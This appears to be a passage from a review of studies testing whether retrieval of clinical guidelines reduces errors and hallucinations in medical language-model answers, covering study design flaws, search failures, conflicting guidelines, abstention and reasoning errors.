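Three oral surgeons rated the same answers and found an accuracy gain of 0.61 points, almost the same as the judge's. Software had removed every citation and every reference to supplied text to hide which answers came from a model with the guideline, but the surgeons still identified this correctly in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses. Raters who expect retrieval to help may score its answers generously if they can recognise them. The scores also shifted between rounds of rating. GPT-5 with the guideline attached through OpenAI's own interface (a Custom GPT) averaged 3.80 for accuracy in an earlier round and 4.78 in this one.

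This weakens the judge's results too, because the researchers had validated the judge against these surgeons. The close agreement between them (a rank correlation of 0.81) could mean that both were right or that both favoured the same style of answer. The researchers also reported agreement for all the answers together, but correcting for the judge's mistakes would require separate figures for answers with and without the guideline.

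Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rest their causal claim mainly on two measures computed from the software's logs without a rater. The first is the search's success rate, which was 92%. The second is the share of answers that cite a location in the retrieved passages, which rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. The paper concedes that the 0% was inevitable, because a closed-book model has no retrieved passages to cite. The two measures show that the search worked and that the models used its results, but not that the answers became more accurate. The best evidence for that is still the judge's hallucination flag, which at least compares each answer with a written reference.

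The earlier round of rating points the other way. In autumn 2025 the surgeons had read 150 answers from each of six systems, under codes instead of names, and marked any that contained a hallucination:

| System | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2, closed-book | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, closed-book | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, closed-book | 5.3% |
| GPT-5 with the guideline (Custom GPT) | 7.3% |
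| GPT-OSS-120B, closed-book | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 with a search of scientific literature (ConsensusGPT) | 11.3% |

The system with the guideline did worse than three of the four models without documents. This comparison was unpaired because the round did not test GPT-5 without documents. That does not explain why Mistral's rate was 1.3% here and 36% in the judge's scoring. Vollmer and colleagues treat the two sets of figures as not comparable and replace the earlier set with the later one. Yet the written definitions were nearly the same, since both covered fabrication and any claim that contradicted the reference answer.

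The surgeons probably applied their definition of hallucination more narrowly. They gave Mistral an average accuracy of only 2.63, on a scale where 2 means mostly incorrect, so many of its answers must have contained errors that they did not label as hallucinations. If they reserved the label for invention, the first round suggests that closed-book models seldom invented things and that the guideline did not reduce this. The retrieval system's citations may also have raised its hallucination count, because the surgeons' definition included invented citations, which a model that cites nothing cannot produce. The system named the guideline in 89.3% of its answers, often with chapter and recommendation numbers. The fall from 42% to 4% is therefore best read as a fall in answers that conflict with the guideline, a broader category than fabrication.

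In one further arm, the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct guideline section by hand (oracle evidence). It produced no hallucinations in 50 answers, a negligible improvement on the one in 50 with ordinary retrieval. Its accuracy score rose to 4.96, which was 0.52 points higher than with ordinary retrieval. That gain was larger than the 0.36 points ordinary retrieval had added to the closed-book score, so a better search could still help this model considerably. No other model had this test.

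### Stroke, contrast media, NICE guidelines and prostate screening

Human experts found a large gain in a smaller paired test with an older model. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, wrote 85 questions on two German guidelines, one on narrowing of the carotid artery and one on acute stroke. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered all of them with and without retrieval. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist, who did not know which model had written an answer, graded each one:

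| GPT-4o-mini | Correct | Inaccurate but not harmful | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 20.0% | 47.1% | 32.9% |
| With retrieval | 57.6% | 27.1% | 15.3% |

This comparison isolates the effect of retrieval for only one model. The other three models in the study always had retrieval, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still answered 10.6% of questions incorrectly. Incorrect answers included those that were critically incomplete or missed the question, so the error rates cover more than hallucinations. Across all four models with retrieval, Vach and colleagues traced 80% of the incorrect answers to the search, which had often returned the wrong passage or an unreadable table. This is consistent with the oracle result from the oral cancer study.

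Hospitals that cannot send patient data to an outside company need a model small enough to run on their own computers. *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, Llama 3.2 11B from 2024, on 100 invented cases about the iodine-based dyes that patients receive before some CT scans. One radiologist found hallucinations in 8% of the answers it gave without retrieval and in none of those it gave with retrieval. In one case, the model without retrieval suggested a total dose of 5 to 10 mL for a three-year-old weighing 15 kg, and retrieval corrected this to between 22.5 and 30 mL.

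This test also isolates the effect of retrieval in one model. But by the rule of three, no hallucinations in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Three larger commercial models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, also had no hallucinations, even without retrieval. The radiologist ranked all three above the small model with retrieval. On these cases, a hospital free to choose its model could have removed the hallucinations just as well by switching to a better one. Wada and colleagues suspect that the commercial models' perfect record reflects the tidy, invented cases more than how the models would perform in practice.

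In the NICE study, Lewis and colleagues also compared the same models with and without retrieval, but only on automated scores for relevance to the question and faithfulness to the guideline text. With retrieval, faithfulness rose from 34.8% to 99.5% for o4-mini and from 59.6% to 99.3% for GPT-4.1, both 2025 models. An automated judge checked each claim against the guideline text. The models without retrieval did not see that text, and any true statement they made that went beyond it counted against them. o4-mini's rise of 64.7 percentage points therefore shows that the model kept to the retrieved passages, but it greatly overstates how many false statements retrieval removed. The instructions also differed, as only the models with retrieval received detailed rules and examples.

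The 67% fall in unsafe responses reported in the same study's abstract is the difference between two models that both had retrieval. Seven clinicians each reviewed 70 answers from each model and marked an average of 3.0 as unsafe for o4-mini and 1.0 for GPT-4.1. They did not rate any closed-book answers, so the study offers no evidence on whether retrieval made answers safer. Most of the unsafe answers left out key details, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening, and the faithfulness score cannot detect omissions.

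*Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models in Guideline-Concordant Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing* (2025) compared a retrieval system with five junior doctors on 44 invented patients who might need a PSA test, the blood test used to screen for prostate cancer. The system, which used OpenAI and Anthropic models with the European and American urology guidelines, gave advice that agreed with at least one guideline in 95.5% of 220 responses. The doctors scored 62.3% from memory and 74.1% when they could look things up.

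The study did not test the model without the guidelines, so it cannot show what retrieval contributed. A calculator also screened out patients over 72 or with a life expectancy under ten years before the model searched the guidelines, which settled some cases by rule. When the two guidelines disagreed, the system gave both recommendations, while the doctors usually chose one. The 220 responses came from running 44 cases five times. The system gave the same answer every time, so its ten errors came from only two cases. The doctors' open-book result is also a weak benchmark, because they spent an average of 28 seconds per case with references and 23 without, and five extra seconds is too short to consult guidelines of 239 and 47 pages. The study does show that the system was more accurate than junior doctors working at that speed.

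### Antibiotics before dental work

Some dental procedures can release bacteria that infect the heart, so dentists give antibiotics beforehand to patients at high risk. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether retrieval from the American Heart Association's 2021 guidance improved answers to 28 true-or-false questions about this use of antibiotics. GPT-4o scored 78.6% both with and without retrieval, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with it. All three models date from 2024.

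This result is often cited as a counterexample. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses it as evidence that retrieval does not always help. But the result depends on one sentence in the prompt. When the prompt began with "You are an experienced dentist", retrieval raised the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini, and only Claude did worse. None of the differences was statistically significant, and each question accounts for 3.6 percentage points. The statistical test may also have been unable to detect a difference. If it paired the five repeated runs of each model, as the description suggests, its smallest possible p-value was 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

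This is also not quite a paired test, because the closed-book scores came from the team's earlier study and the companies may have updated their models in between. The scoring could also have penalised retrieval. It counted expressions of uncertainty and refusals as wrong, so a reply that the retrieved passages did not settle the question would get no credit. That might explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model tested only with retrieval, scored 42.1%, worse than guessing.

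Rewthamrongsris and colleagues offer two explanations that would apply elsewhere. The American guidance is well known and was probably in the models' training data, so retrieval had little to add. Its key content is also in tables, which the search may have handled badly. In *Re*, a letter to the journal, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) argue that such results reflect the whole system of prompt, search settings and model, and that researchers should report all of it. They also want studies to distinguish between the two kinds of mistake, which an accuracy score counts equally. Withholding antibiotics from a patient with an artificial heart valve could be fatal, while giving them to someone at low risk usually does much less harm.

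Averaged over many studies, retrieval has a positive but modest effect. A 2025 meta-analysis cited by Vollmer and colleagues found a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). The odds are the number of good answers divided by the number of bad ones, so a model that is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5. Multiplying by 1.35 gives odds of 2.03, or being right 67% of the time. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues describe the result as an improvement by a factor of 1.35, which would mean 81% if the factor applied to accuracy instead of odds.

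On the same scale, the fall in hallucinations from 42% to 4% is an odds ratio of about 18. The two figures differ so much partly because the meta-analysis combines different tasks and measures of success. It also includes unpaired comparisons such as Almanac's, so it does not isolate the effect of retrieval either. It supports the claim that retrieval usually helps, but does not show how much a particular hospital would gain.

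### Questions written from the guideline

The main objection to these tests is that they are circular. The researchers write questions from a guideline, take the correct answers from the same guideline, and then find that a system with access to that guideline does best. A third of the oral cancer questions asked for a recommendation and its strength. A closed-book model could give sound medical advice and still lose marks for not knowing how strongly the German guideline recommends it. Every model had standard instructions to refer to current medical guidelines, but the instructions did not name the German one, so an answer based on American guidance could count as an error. An answer recommending a newer treatment could also count as an error, because the reference answers dated from 2021 and the models answered in 2026.

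There is slight evidence that this matters. The researchers selected the 25 additional questions directly from the guideline's recommendations, and accuracy on these rose by 1.11 points instead of 0.64.

Vollmer and colleagues reply that they never meant to show that a model scores higher on a guideline it has been given, which they call unsurprising. They say the study separates the effect of retrieval from the ability of the base model, and shows that hallucinations fell in every model while accuracy rose mainly in the weaker ones. They also argue that tracing each recommendation to a dated document will stay useful even if better models make the accuracy gain disappear. This is a reasonable defense of the comparison between models, but it leaves the size of the gain open to the objection.

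A stronger defence is that a hospital usually wants answers that follow its chosen guideline, so agreement with that guideline is the right thing to measure. Access to the text also does not guarantee better answers. Retrieval made no clear difference on the endocarditis questions, even though they came from the document the system searched.

There is some evidence that other documents work nearly as well. ConsensusGPT ran on GPT-5 and searched scientific papers instead of the German guideline. The surgeons gave it an average accuracy of 3.50 in the first round, not significantly below the 3.80 for GPT-5 with the guideline. The judge flagged 118 of 650 answers (18.2%), and 116 of those came from the five models in the paired test. The other two were among the 150 answers from ConsensusGPT, Custom GPT and the oracle test combined, so ConsensusGPT had at most two flagged answers in 50. If that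 count is right, the benefit cannot come only from having the document that the questions were written from. However, the surgeons' first-round figure for ConsensusGPT was 11.3%, which conflicts with the judge's count, as their other figures do.

Questions from an independent source would be a better test. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* (2025) tested a system called Med-RISE, which searches textbooks, research articles, guidelines and approved websites, on 200 questions from each of four collections. Two collections come from medical exams and one from published research abstracts, and the researchers developed the fourth with ophthalmologists for this study. Four models from 2022 and 2023 answered the questions with and without Med-RISE. With it, their accuracy rose by 9.8 to 16.3 percentage points. Hallucinations, which two physicians identified in the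 models' written reasoning, fell by 11.8 to 18 points.

These gains are smaller than in the oral cancer study, as expected if the objection is right, though the models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Med-RISE also rewrites the question, checks the claims in its answer and applies 24 safety rules, so the study measures the combined effect of retrieval and these other steps. The test questions are also not fully independent of the database, which includes the main textbooks that students use to prepare for the US licensing exam.

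The exam results only partly support the idea that weaker models gain most. On US licensing questions, GPT-3.5 rose from 47% to 70% with retrieval, and GPT-4 from 76% to 86.5%. The two smallest models, Vicuna-13B and ChatGLM-6B, started at 27% and 23% and gained two points or less. A model may need some minimum ability before it can use the retrieved text. If so, retrieval would help mid-range models most.

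Researchers can also measure how much of a score comes from overlap between the questions and the documents. Yuan and colleagues did this for a system that works out where in the brain a seizure began, which retrieves similar cases with known answers instead of guidelines. A simple program that copied the answer from the most similar case, without using a language model, scored 55.7 out of 100. The score fell to 50.4 when they prevented matches between cases with identical descriptions, and to 49.0 when they prevented matches between cases from the same publication. A study of guidelines could run a similar check by grading the top retrieved passage as if it were the answer. If the passage alone scored nearly as well as the model, the questions would be testing search more than medical judgement.

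The practical benefit depends on how many of doctors' questions the guideline covers. Suppose it covers 60% of them, hallucinations on those questions fall from 42% to 4%, and the rate on the rest stays at 42%. The overall rate would then be about 19%, a little less than half the closed-book rate. It would be higher if related but irrelevant passages misled the model on questions the guideline doesn't cover.

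### How old the tested models are

Each of these results belongs to a particular generation of models:

| Guideline or task | Strongest models tested both ways | Released | Does the test isolate retrieval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (Med-RISE) | GPT-4 | 2023 | No, it adds rewriting and filters |
| Contrast media | Llama 3.2 11B | 2024 | Yes |
| Stroke and carotid disease | GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | Yes |
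| Endocarditis | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | Not fully, the closed-book scores are older |
| NICE guidelines | GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | Only on automated scores for faithfulness and relevance |
| Prostate screening | None | – | No |
| Oral cancer | GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | Yes |

GPT-5, the most capable model in any of the clean tests, is several releases behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which Zeng and colleagues used in their work on changing guidelines. Newer models will probably make fewer closed-book errors, leaving less for retrieval to correct. In eye care, as noted earlier, recent general models already match a purpose-built system with guidelines. Retrieval should keep its advantage longest on guidelines that are very recent or little read outside one country, because training helps least with those. The German oral cancer guideline is little read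 outside Germany, so results from it may not carry over to a famous American guideline.

Tests of better models will also need more questions. Fifty questions were enough to detect a fall in the hallucination rate from 28% to 4%. If a newer model hallucinated in 5% of its closed-book answers and retrieval halved that rate, the expected difference in 50 questions would be about one answer. A paired test would need at least 300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, and more than 500 if retrieval also made a few correct answers wrong.

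## Errors that remain when the guideline is available

A paired test shows how many errors are left once a model has the guideline, but not what caused them. The search may have missed the right passage, or the model may have had it and misapplied it, and a better search would fix only the first problem. Researchers can tell these causes apart by asking experts to check every stage between the search and the answer, or by altering the evidence on purpose and seeing how the answers change.

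### An expert audit of each stage

The largest audit, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), collected 80,502 judgements from 18 medical experts on 200 questions. Patients had typed half of the questions into an online consultation service, and the rest were case descriptions in the style of the US licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024, answered every question with and without retrieval. Clinical guidelines were a small part of the collection searched, which also included 23.9 million PubMed articles, Wikipedia, 18 textbooks and a teaching reference.

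Each question had a reference answer broken down into "must-have" statements, the facts a correct answer needs. The 1,925 statements averaged nearly ten per question. The search returned 16 passages per question, and annotators compared every passage with every must-have statement. A passage counted as relevant only if it supported at least one statement, even partially. Annotators then traced each reference in the models' answers to the passage it came from. Finally, medical residents and fellows marked each statement in the answers as true or false and checked which must-have statements the answers included.

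| Search results | Patients' questions | Exam cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Must-have statements that any passage supported | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The models therefore had to supply two thirds of the essential content from their training. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages that the search found, and Llama cited 28%. Both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. More than a third of Llama's references matched no retrieved passage, and the team could not confirm the existence of 77% of those.

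With retrieval, both models did slightly worse on every measure:

| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without a false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

Some of these falls may be due to chance. GPT-4o's 6-point fall, from 68% to 62%, is a net change of 12 answers in 200. On the coin-toss test for paired results, that fall would be statistically significant only if 30 or fewer answers changed in total. Annotators also agreed only moderately on which statements were true (0.51 on a scale similar to kappa). The audit is good evidence that retrieval from this collection did not help these models, but weaker evidence that it harmed them.

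The clearest sign of harm is in the must-have statements that no passage supported. Llama included 51.3% of these without retrieval but only 44.8% with it, so the passages seem to have made it leave out facts it would otherwise have included. GPT-4o's share fell from 64.2% to 62.1%. When a model cited a passage that supported a must-have statement, it included that statement more often than it had without retrieval (71.7% versus 68.2% for GPT-4o, and 56.9% versus 50.5% for Llama). This second comparison overstates the benefit of retrieval, because a model tends to cite a passage when it has used the fact in it.

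The search did far worse here than in the German oral cancer study, where the right section was among five passages for 92% of questions. The German study searched a single guideline, and the researchers had written the questions from it. Kim and colleagues searched millions of documents for answers to questions that came from elsewhere, and they judged relevance more strictly. A hospital that searches a few hundred guidelines to answer its doctors' questions would probably get results somewhere in between.

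Kim and colleagues also tried two fixes. They trained a model to discard irrelevant passages, and they had the answering model draft a reply and then search with the draft instead of the original question. On five sets of exam questions, the two fixes together, at the best setting for each set, raised Llama's accuracy by 1.1 to 12 points over its score without retrieval. GPT-4o gained only on the two hardest sets, by 3.4 and 6.6 points.

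### Altering the evidence

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how models answer when given better passages, which an audit cannot show. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, they gave 34 open-weight models the same 200 text-only, multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. Before any model answered, a radiologist labelled the options that would be high-risk errors.

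| What the models received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (closed-book) | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Clean evidence plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model accepts | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

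Standard retrieval searched Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, once. Agentic retrieval worked in several steps and compiled its results into a structured report. Standard retrieval reduced high-risk errors only about a quarter as much as clean evidence did, and agentic retrieval less than a fifth as much.

Clean evidence gives an upper bound on performance because the radiologist wrote it knowing the answer. It was a note, typically 32 words long, explaining why the correct option was correct. No search engine could produce such a note, because a guideline states only a general rule and someone still has to work out whether it fits the patient. The radiologist had already done that for the model, so a hospital should not expect to reach the 2.6% error rate by improving its search.

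The distracting sentence was also a mild test. It was not allowed to make the correct answer wrong or the question ambiguous, and text from a real search contains many more distractions. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, but high-risk errors rose by about a third.

"Dangerous overconfidence" means a wrong answer that is clinically risky and that the model gives consistently. The researchers asked a model the same question repeatedly and measured how much its choices varied. If it chose the same option every time, its confidence was 1, and the threshold for overconfidence was 0.80. A standard formula for this is

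confidence = 1 − H / log K

where K is the number of options and H is the entropy of the choices, a measure of how widely they spread. With four options and 20 attempts, 19 identical choices give a confidence of 0.86 and 18 give 0.77 if the others all fall on one alternative. The measure is about stability, so a model that has learned something false can score 1.

Models were almost as confident in their high-risk errors as in their correct answers. Without retrieval, confidence averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. With agentic retrieval, the gap narrowed to 96.8% and 93.0%. Agentic retrieval was more accurate than standard retrieval but also produced more dangerous overconfidence. Compared with no retrieval, dangerous overconfidence fell in 14 models and rose in 18. When a report assembles evidence for the wrong diagnosis, the model may become more confident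 in that diagnosis.

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety and accuracy diverge, but their figures only partly support this. High-risk errors made up 45% of wrong answers in the closed-book condition and 44% with clean evidence. Clean evidence made models safer because they were wrong less often, but their remaining errors were about as likely to be dangerous. The figures do show a divergence between the two kinds of retrieval, with high-risk errors making up 40% of wrong answers for standard retrieval and 47% for agentic retrieval.

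The absolute rates also depend on one radiologist's view of what is dangerous. A second radiologist labelled all the options independently and agreed on 59.8% of the high-risk labels. The first had flagged a third of the options, and two people who each flagged a third at random would agree on about 56%. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable because every condition uses the same labels.

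High-risk errors were also concentrated in a small share of the questions. In the closed-book condition, 15 of the 200 questions accounted for about 46% of these errors, and all 34 models got one question wrong. Taking a majority vote among several models is therefore weak protection. On average, all three models in a voting group chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions when the models had no evidence and on 6.5% with standard retrieval.

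### Missed passages and passages about other patients

When the search misses the right passage, it still returns another one. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people. The search returned text about Poison Ivy, the comic-book villain, and Llama described the character. That mistake is easy to spot, but most search misses are not. In the study of German stroke guidelines described earlier, search failures accounted for 80% of the incorrect answers.

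A retrieved passage can also be on the right subject but apply to a different kind of patient. GPT-4o correctly called a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal without retrieval, but called it abnormal with retrieval because a passage from another context gave 25 as the upper limit. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical cases, treats the broader problem as a distinct type of failure, in which advice follows general guidelines but does not suit a patient's other illnesses or allergies.

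An experiment on chest X-rays shows most clearly how text about other patients can mislead a model. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, asked a model to write reports on 100 X-rays, with and without the reports of the three most similar X-rays from other patients. Retrieval helped the model find real disease, raising its F1 score, which combines the share of reported findings that were real with the share of real findings reported, from 0.20 to 0.40. But in 76% of cases the new report also contained a finding that was in the retrieved reports and not in the patient's own. Chance overlap would explain only 18%. With deliberately mismatched reports, the figure was 98%. The model often copied whole phrases, including one about an absent breast.

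The retrieved texts were reports on other patients, not guidelines, and the model was LLaVA-1.5, a small general-purpose system from 2023 that missed most real findings in every condition. The 76% is therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would misapply a guideline. The errors arose because image similarity depended mostly on anatomy and how the picture was taken, so 24 of 28 normal X-rays retrieved at least one abnormal report. Higher similarity scores did not reliably mean fewer copied findings, as the rate was 80%, 80%, 60% and 84% from the least similar quarter of cases to the most similar. Text search has the same weakness when it scores a passage by topic, as in the earlier example of catheter treatment for a patient whose symptoms had lasted too long.

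Filtering by diagnosis worked better. When Idoko and colleagues kept only reports whose diagnoses overlapped sufficiently with the patient's, they removed 61% of the unsupported findings from the evidence and lost no useful ones. However, they used the patient's true diagnoses, which a working system would not have. The equivalent for guidelines would be to check age, pregnancy, kidney function and other conditions before a passage reaches the model.

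Even a well-matched passage can make an answer less useful. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) evaluates a maternal-health assistant that runs without an internet connection. In cases on blood pressure and the start of antenatal care, the retrieved passages were on the right subject, but the model answered less directly than it had without them. In four other cases, retrieved text entered the answer and made it less focused or less appropriate.

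### Old editions and conflicting guidelines

Guidelines in a collection can contradict each other, and retrieval cannot resolve the conflict. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports 16 cases in which two retrieved passages gave conflicting advice on the same question. One reference said to repeat emergency contraception if the woman vomits within three hours, while the World Health Organization (WHO) says two. One WHO document started the active phase of labour at 4 cm of dilatation and another at 5 cm. An answer that cites either document is fully grounded, but a midwife who follows the 4 cm definition would start to worry about slow progress earlier.

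The error in the labour example probably reflects outdated guidance, since WHO adopted the 5 cm threshold in 2018. No published study appears to measure how often medical retrieval systems return a superseded edition. The nearest evidence is the test by Zeng and colleagues described earlier, in which even GPT-5.6 Sol did not always incorporate a change completely when given the newer evidence. If the search returns only the old edition, nothing in the prompt shows that the advice has changed. Removing old editions and storing a date with each passage would address this more reliably than a better model.

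Current guidelines from different organisations can also disagree for good reasons, such as different populations or different views of the same trials. Choosing the newest guideline does not resolve these disagreements. The system can follow an order of priority that the hospital has set, or show both recommendations, as the prostate screening system did. Showing both discloses the disagreement but leaves the decision to the clinician, who may have asked because the choice was unclear.

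### Questions the guideline does not answer

Guidelines cover common situations, so some questions have no applicable recommendation. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tests models on such cases and lets them search published case reports instead. Retrieval helped, but the models still made many errors even when researchers gave them the correct report. For GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than 40% of these errors came from doing a different task from the one in the question. For example, a model asked for one specific action might propose several treatments. Some of these answers may have included the right action, but a clinician would still have to pick it out. An automated judge classified the errors, and people spot-checked the classifications.

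Sometimes a system should not answer. If a doctor asks for the dose of tarovexan, the invented blood thinner from the earlier example, without giving the patient's kidney function, the system should ask for that information first. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested abstention with questions that researchers had altered. Annotators judged that a clinician would decline to answer, ask for more information or order tests in 38 of 49 cases. The model abstained in five of those 38, or 13%, and in two cases where it should have answered. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 4% to 28%, but even 28% would be poor.

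*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) summarises research, mostly from outside medicine, which found that models often answer when the retrieved text is insufficient. In one experiment with small models, an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. This matters for guidelines because a search nearly always returns something that looks related. A guideline may also cover only part of a question. If it gives the dose of tarovexan but does not mention breastfeeding, the system should answer a question about the dose and decline one about breastfeeding, even when a user asks both in the same sentence.

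Another approach is to have software detect unanswerable questions and block the reply. *MAM-AI* tested the search engine's own scores and a check on the finished answer, but neither identified which questions could be answered from the documents. Dangerous errors in the radiology experiment came with high confidence, which suggests that repeated sampling would not solve this either. A midwife working alone at night may also be worse off with no answer than with an imperfect one, so setting the threshold for blocking replies is partly a clinical decision.

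### Citations, websites and tampering

A citation can be genuine without supporting the claim. In an early example from Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, a model gave advice about monophasic defibrillators, but its source mentioned only biphasic ones, which use lower currents. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, 59% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were irrelevant, yet 95.2% of the statements citing them were correct, compared with 97.1% of those citing relevant passages. The gap was larger for Llama, at 85.5% and 93.8%. An irrelevant citation from a strong model is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false, but it wastes the time of the clinician who looks it up and may lead them to stop checking.

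Systems that search the open web can also draw on blogs, news sites and general health portals. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested whitelisting, which restricts a search to approved sites. They put 130 neurology questions to three versions of the AI search engine Perplexity. Each version answered every question four times with the open web and four times with only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Two neurologists graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them:

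| Perplexity version | Correct, open web | Correct, approved sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

The improvement was statistically significant for all three. In Sonar, the weakest, whitelisting also cut the rate of wrong answers by about a third, from 11.7% on the open web. That rate hardly changed in the two stronger versions, so their gain came mainly from turning inaccurate answers into correct ones. The objection about circular tests applies here too, since the researchers wrote the questions from the Academy's guidelines and then restricted the search to the Academy's sites. The result supports whitelisting for a hospital that wants answers to follow a particular society's advice, but it does not show that the Academy's pages are better than other professional sources.

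*MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) offers a partial check, using questions drawn from elsewhere. GPT-3.5, a much older model, scored 68.5% on questions about research abstracts when it retrieved from a medical collection and 60.2% when it retrieved from the open web. On US licensing questions, the scores were nearly the same, at 67.0% and 66.3%. Source quality may therefore matter most when the answer depends on a specific document.

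Someone could also tamper with the documents, and a model that follows its sources would then repeat the false content with a genuine-looking citation. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of how medical models reason, warns that such models are easy to poison with misinformation, but it does not measure this for retrieved guidelines. The mismatched reports in the chest X-ray study roughly indicate how a weak model behaves when its documents are wrong. Checking an answer against the retrieved text cannot detect tampering, so protection depends on controlling who can change the collection and comparing it with the publishers' originals.

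### Missing knowledge or faulty reasoning

A better search will remove errors that come from missing or wrong passages, but not those that come from faulty reasoning. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), which covers 11 models, is the main evidence that faulty reasoning causes most of the remaining errors. Physicians attributed between 64% and 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge. Taken at face value, this would mean that supplying facts could prevent at most about a third of them.

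*Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* reports that models attributed a patient's cough to enalapril, a blood pressure drug that often causes coughing, even though the cough had started before the patient took it. Some models advised stopping the drug. Retrieval could make this mistake worse, because a guideline would correctly confirm that enalapril causes coughs.

The 64% to 72% figure should not be applied to guideline systems without further evidence. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, urges caution because the figure comes from one study and one dataset. The choice of tasks may also have influenced it. The study annotated models' answers on 20 published hospital cases, where the tasks were to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. Each case supplied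 much of the information, so models had fewer chances to make errors from missing knowledge but many chances to make mistakes about timing. It is also hard to tell from an answer whether a model lacked a fact or failed to use it.

*MDIA* (2026) found nearly the opposite on a different set of questions. It examined the cases in which its diagnostic system, which has no guideline retrieval, scored zero on the professional version of OpenAI's HealthBench. It attributed 62.8% of them to gaps in knowledge, such as a 2017 update on preventing endocarditis. These were only the worst failures, and the scoring criteria often required a particular score or publication. The paper also predicted that retrieval would raise the overall score by only 3 to 5 points, but had not yet tested this.

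Experiments that supply the right text seem to favour the first view. Clean evidence raised accuracy in radiology to 94.1%, and the correct guideline section brought one model close to a perfect score on oral cancer. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports a similar result for a routine task, in which a model checked 213 prescriptions for errors, first alone and then with information from the drugs' package inserts. The model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions (19.7%) without the inserts and on 10 (4.7%) with them. Adding the inserts eliminated hallucinations on 33 prescriptions and introduced one on another.

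But the "right text" differed in kind across these experiments. The radiology notes explained why an answer fitted the case, so they supplied reasoning as well as facts, and their success cannot show that facts alone are enough. The oral cancer questions were mostly about the guideline's contents, so the correct section answered them directly. In the rare-disease test, models had to infer the answer from a report about a similar patient, and many errors remained. The prescription study shows both patterns. Package inserts removed most of the invented doses and uses, but eight of the ten remaining hallucinations concerned drug interactions, mostly in patients taking more than two drugs. For these, the model had to combine several inserts because no single passage contained the answer.

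This suggests that the disagreement largely reflects the difference between lookup questions and patient cases. In the whitelisting study, half of the neurology questions were factual, and half described a patient to whom several recommendations might apply. Every version of Perplexity did better on the factual questions, whether or not its search was restricted to approved sites. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro on the open web had the largest gap, with odds of a better rating 4.28 times as high for factual questions. Given its overall accuracy of 81%, that corresponds to roughly 91% correct on facts and 71% on cases. Sonar restricted to approved sites had the smallest gap, with an odds ratio of 1.95, which corresponds to about 84% and 73%. OpenEvidence, a commercial search tool for clinicians, had no significant gap, so the difference is not inevitable.

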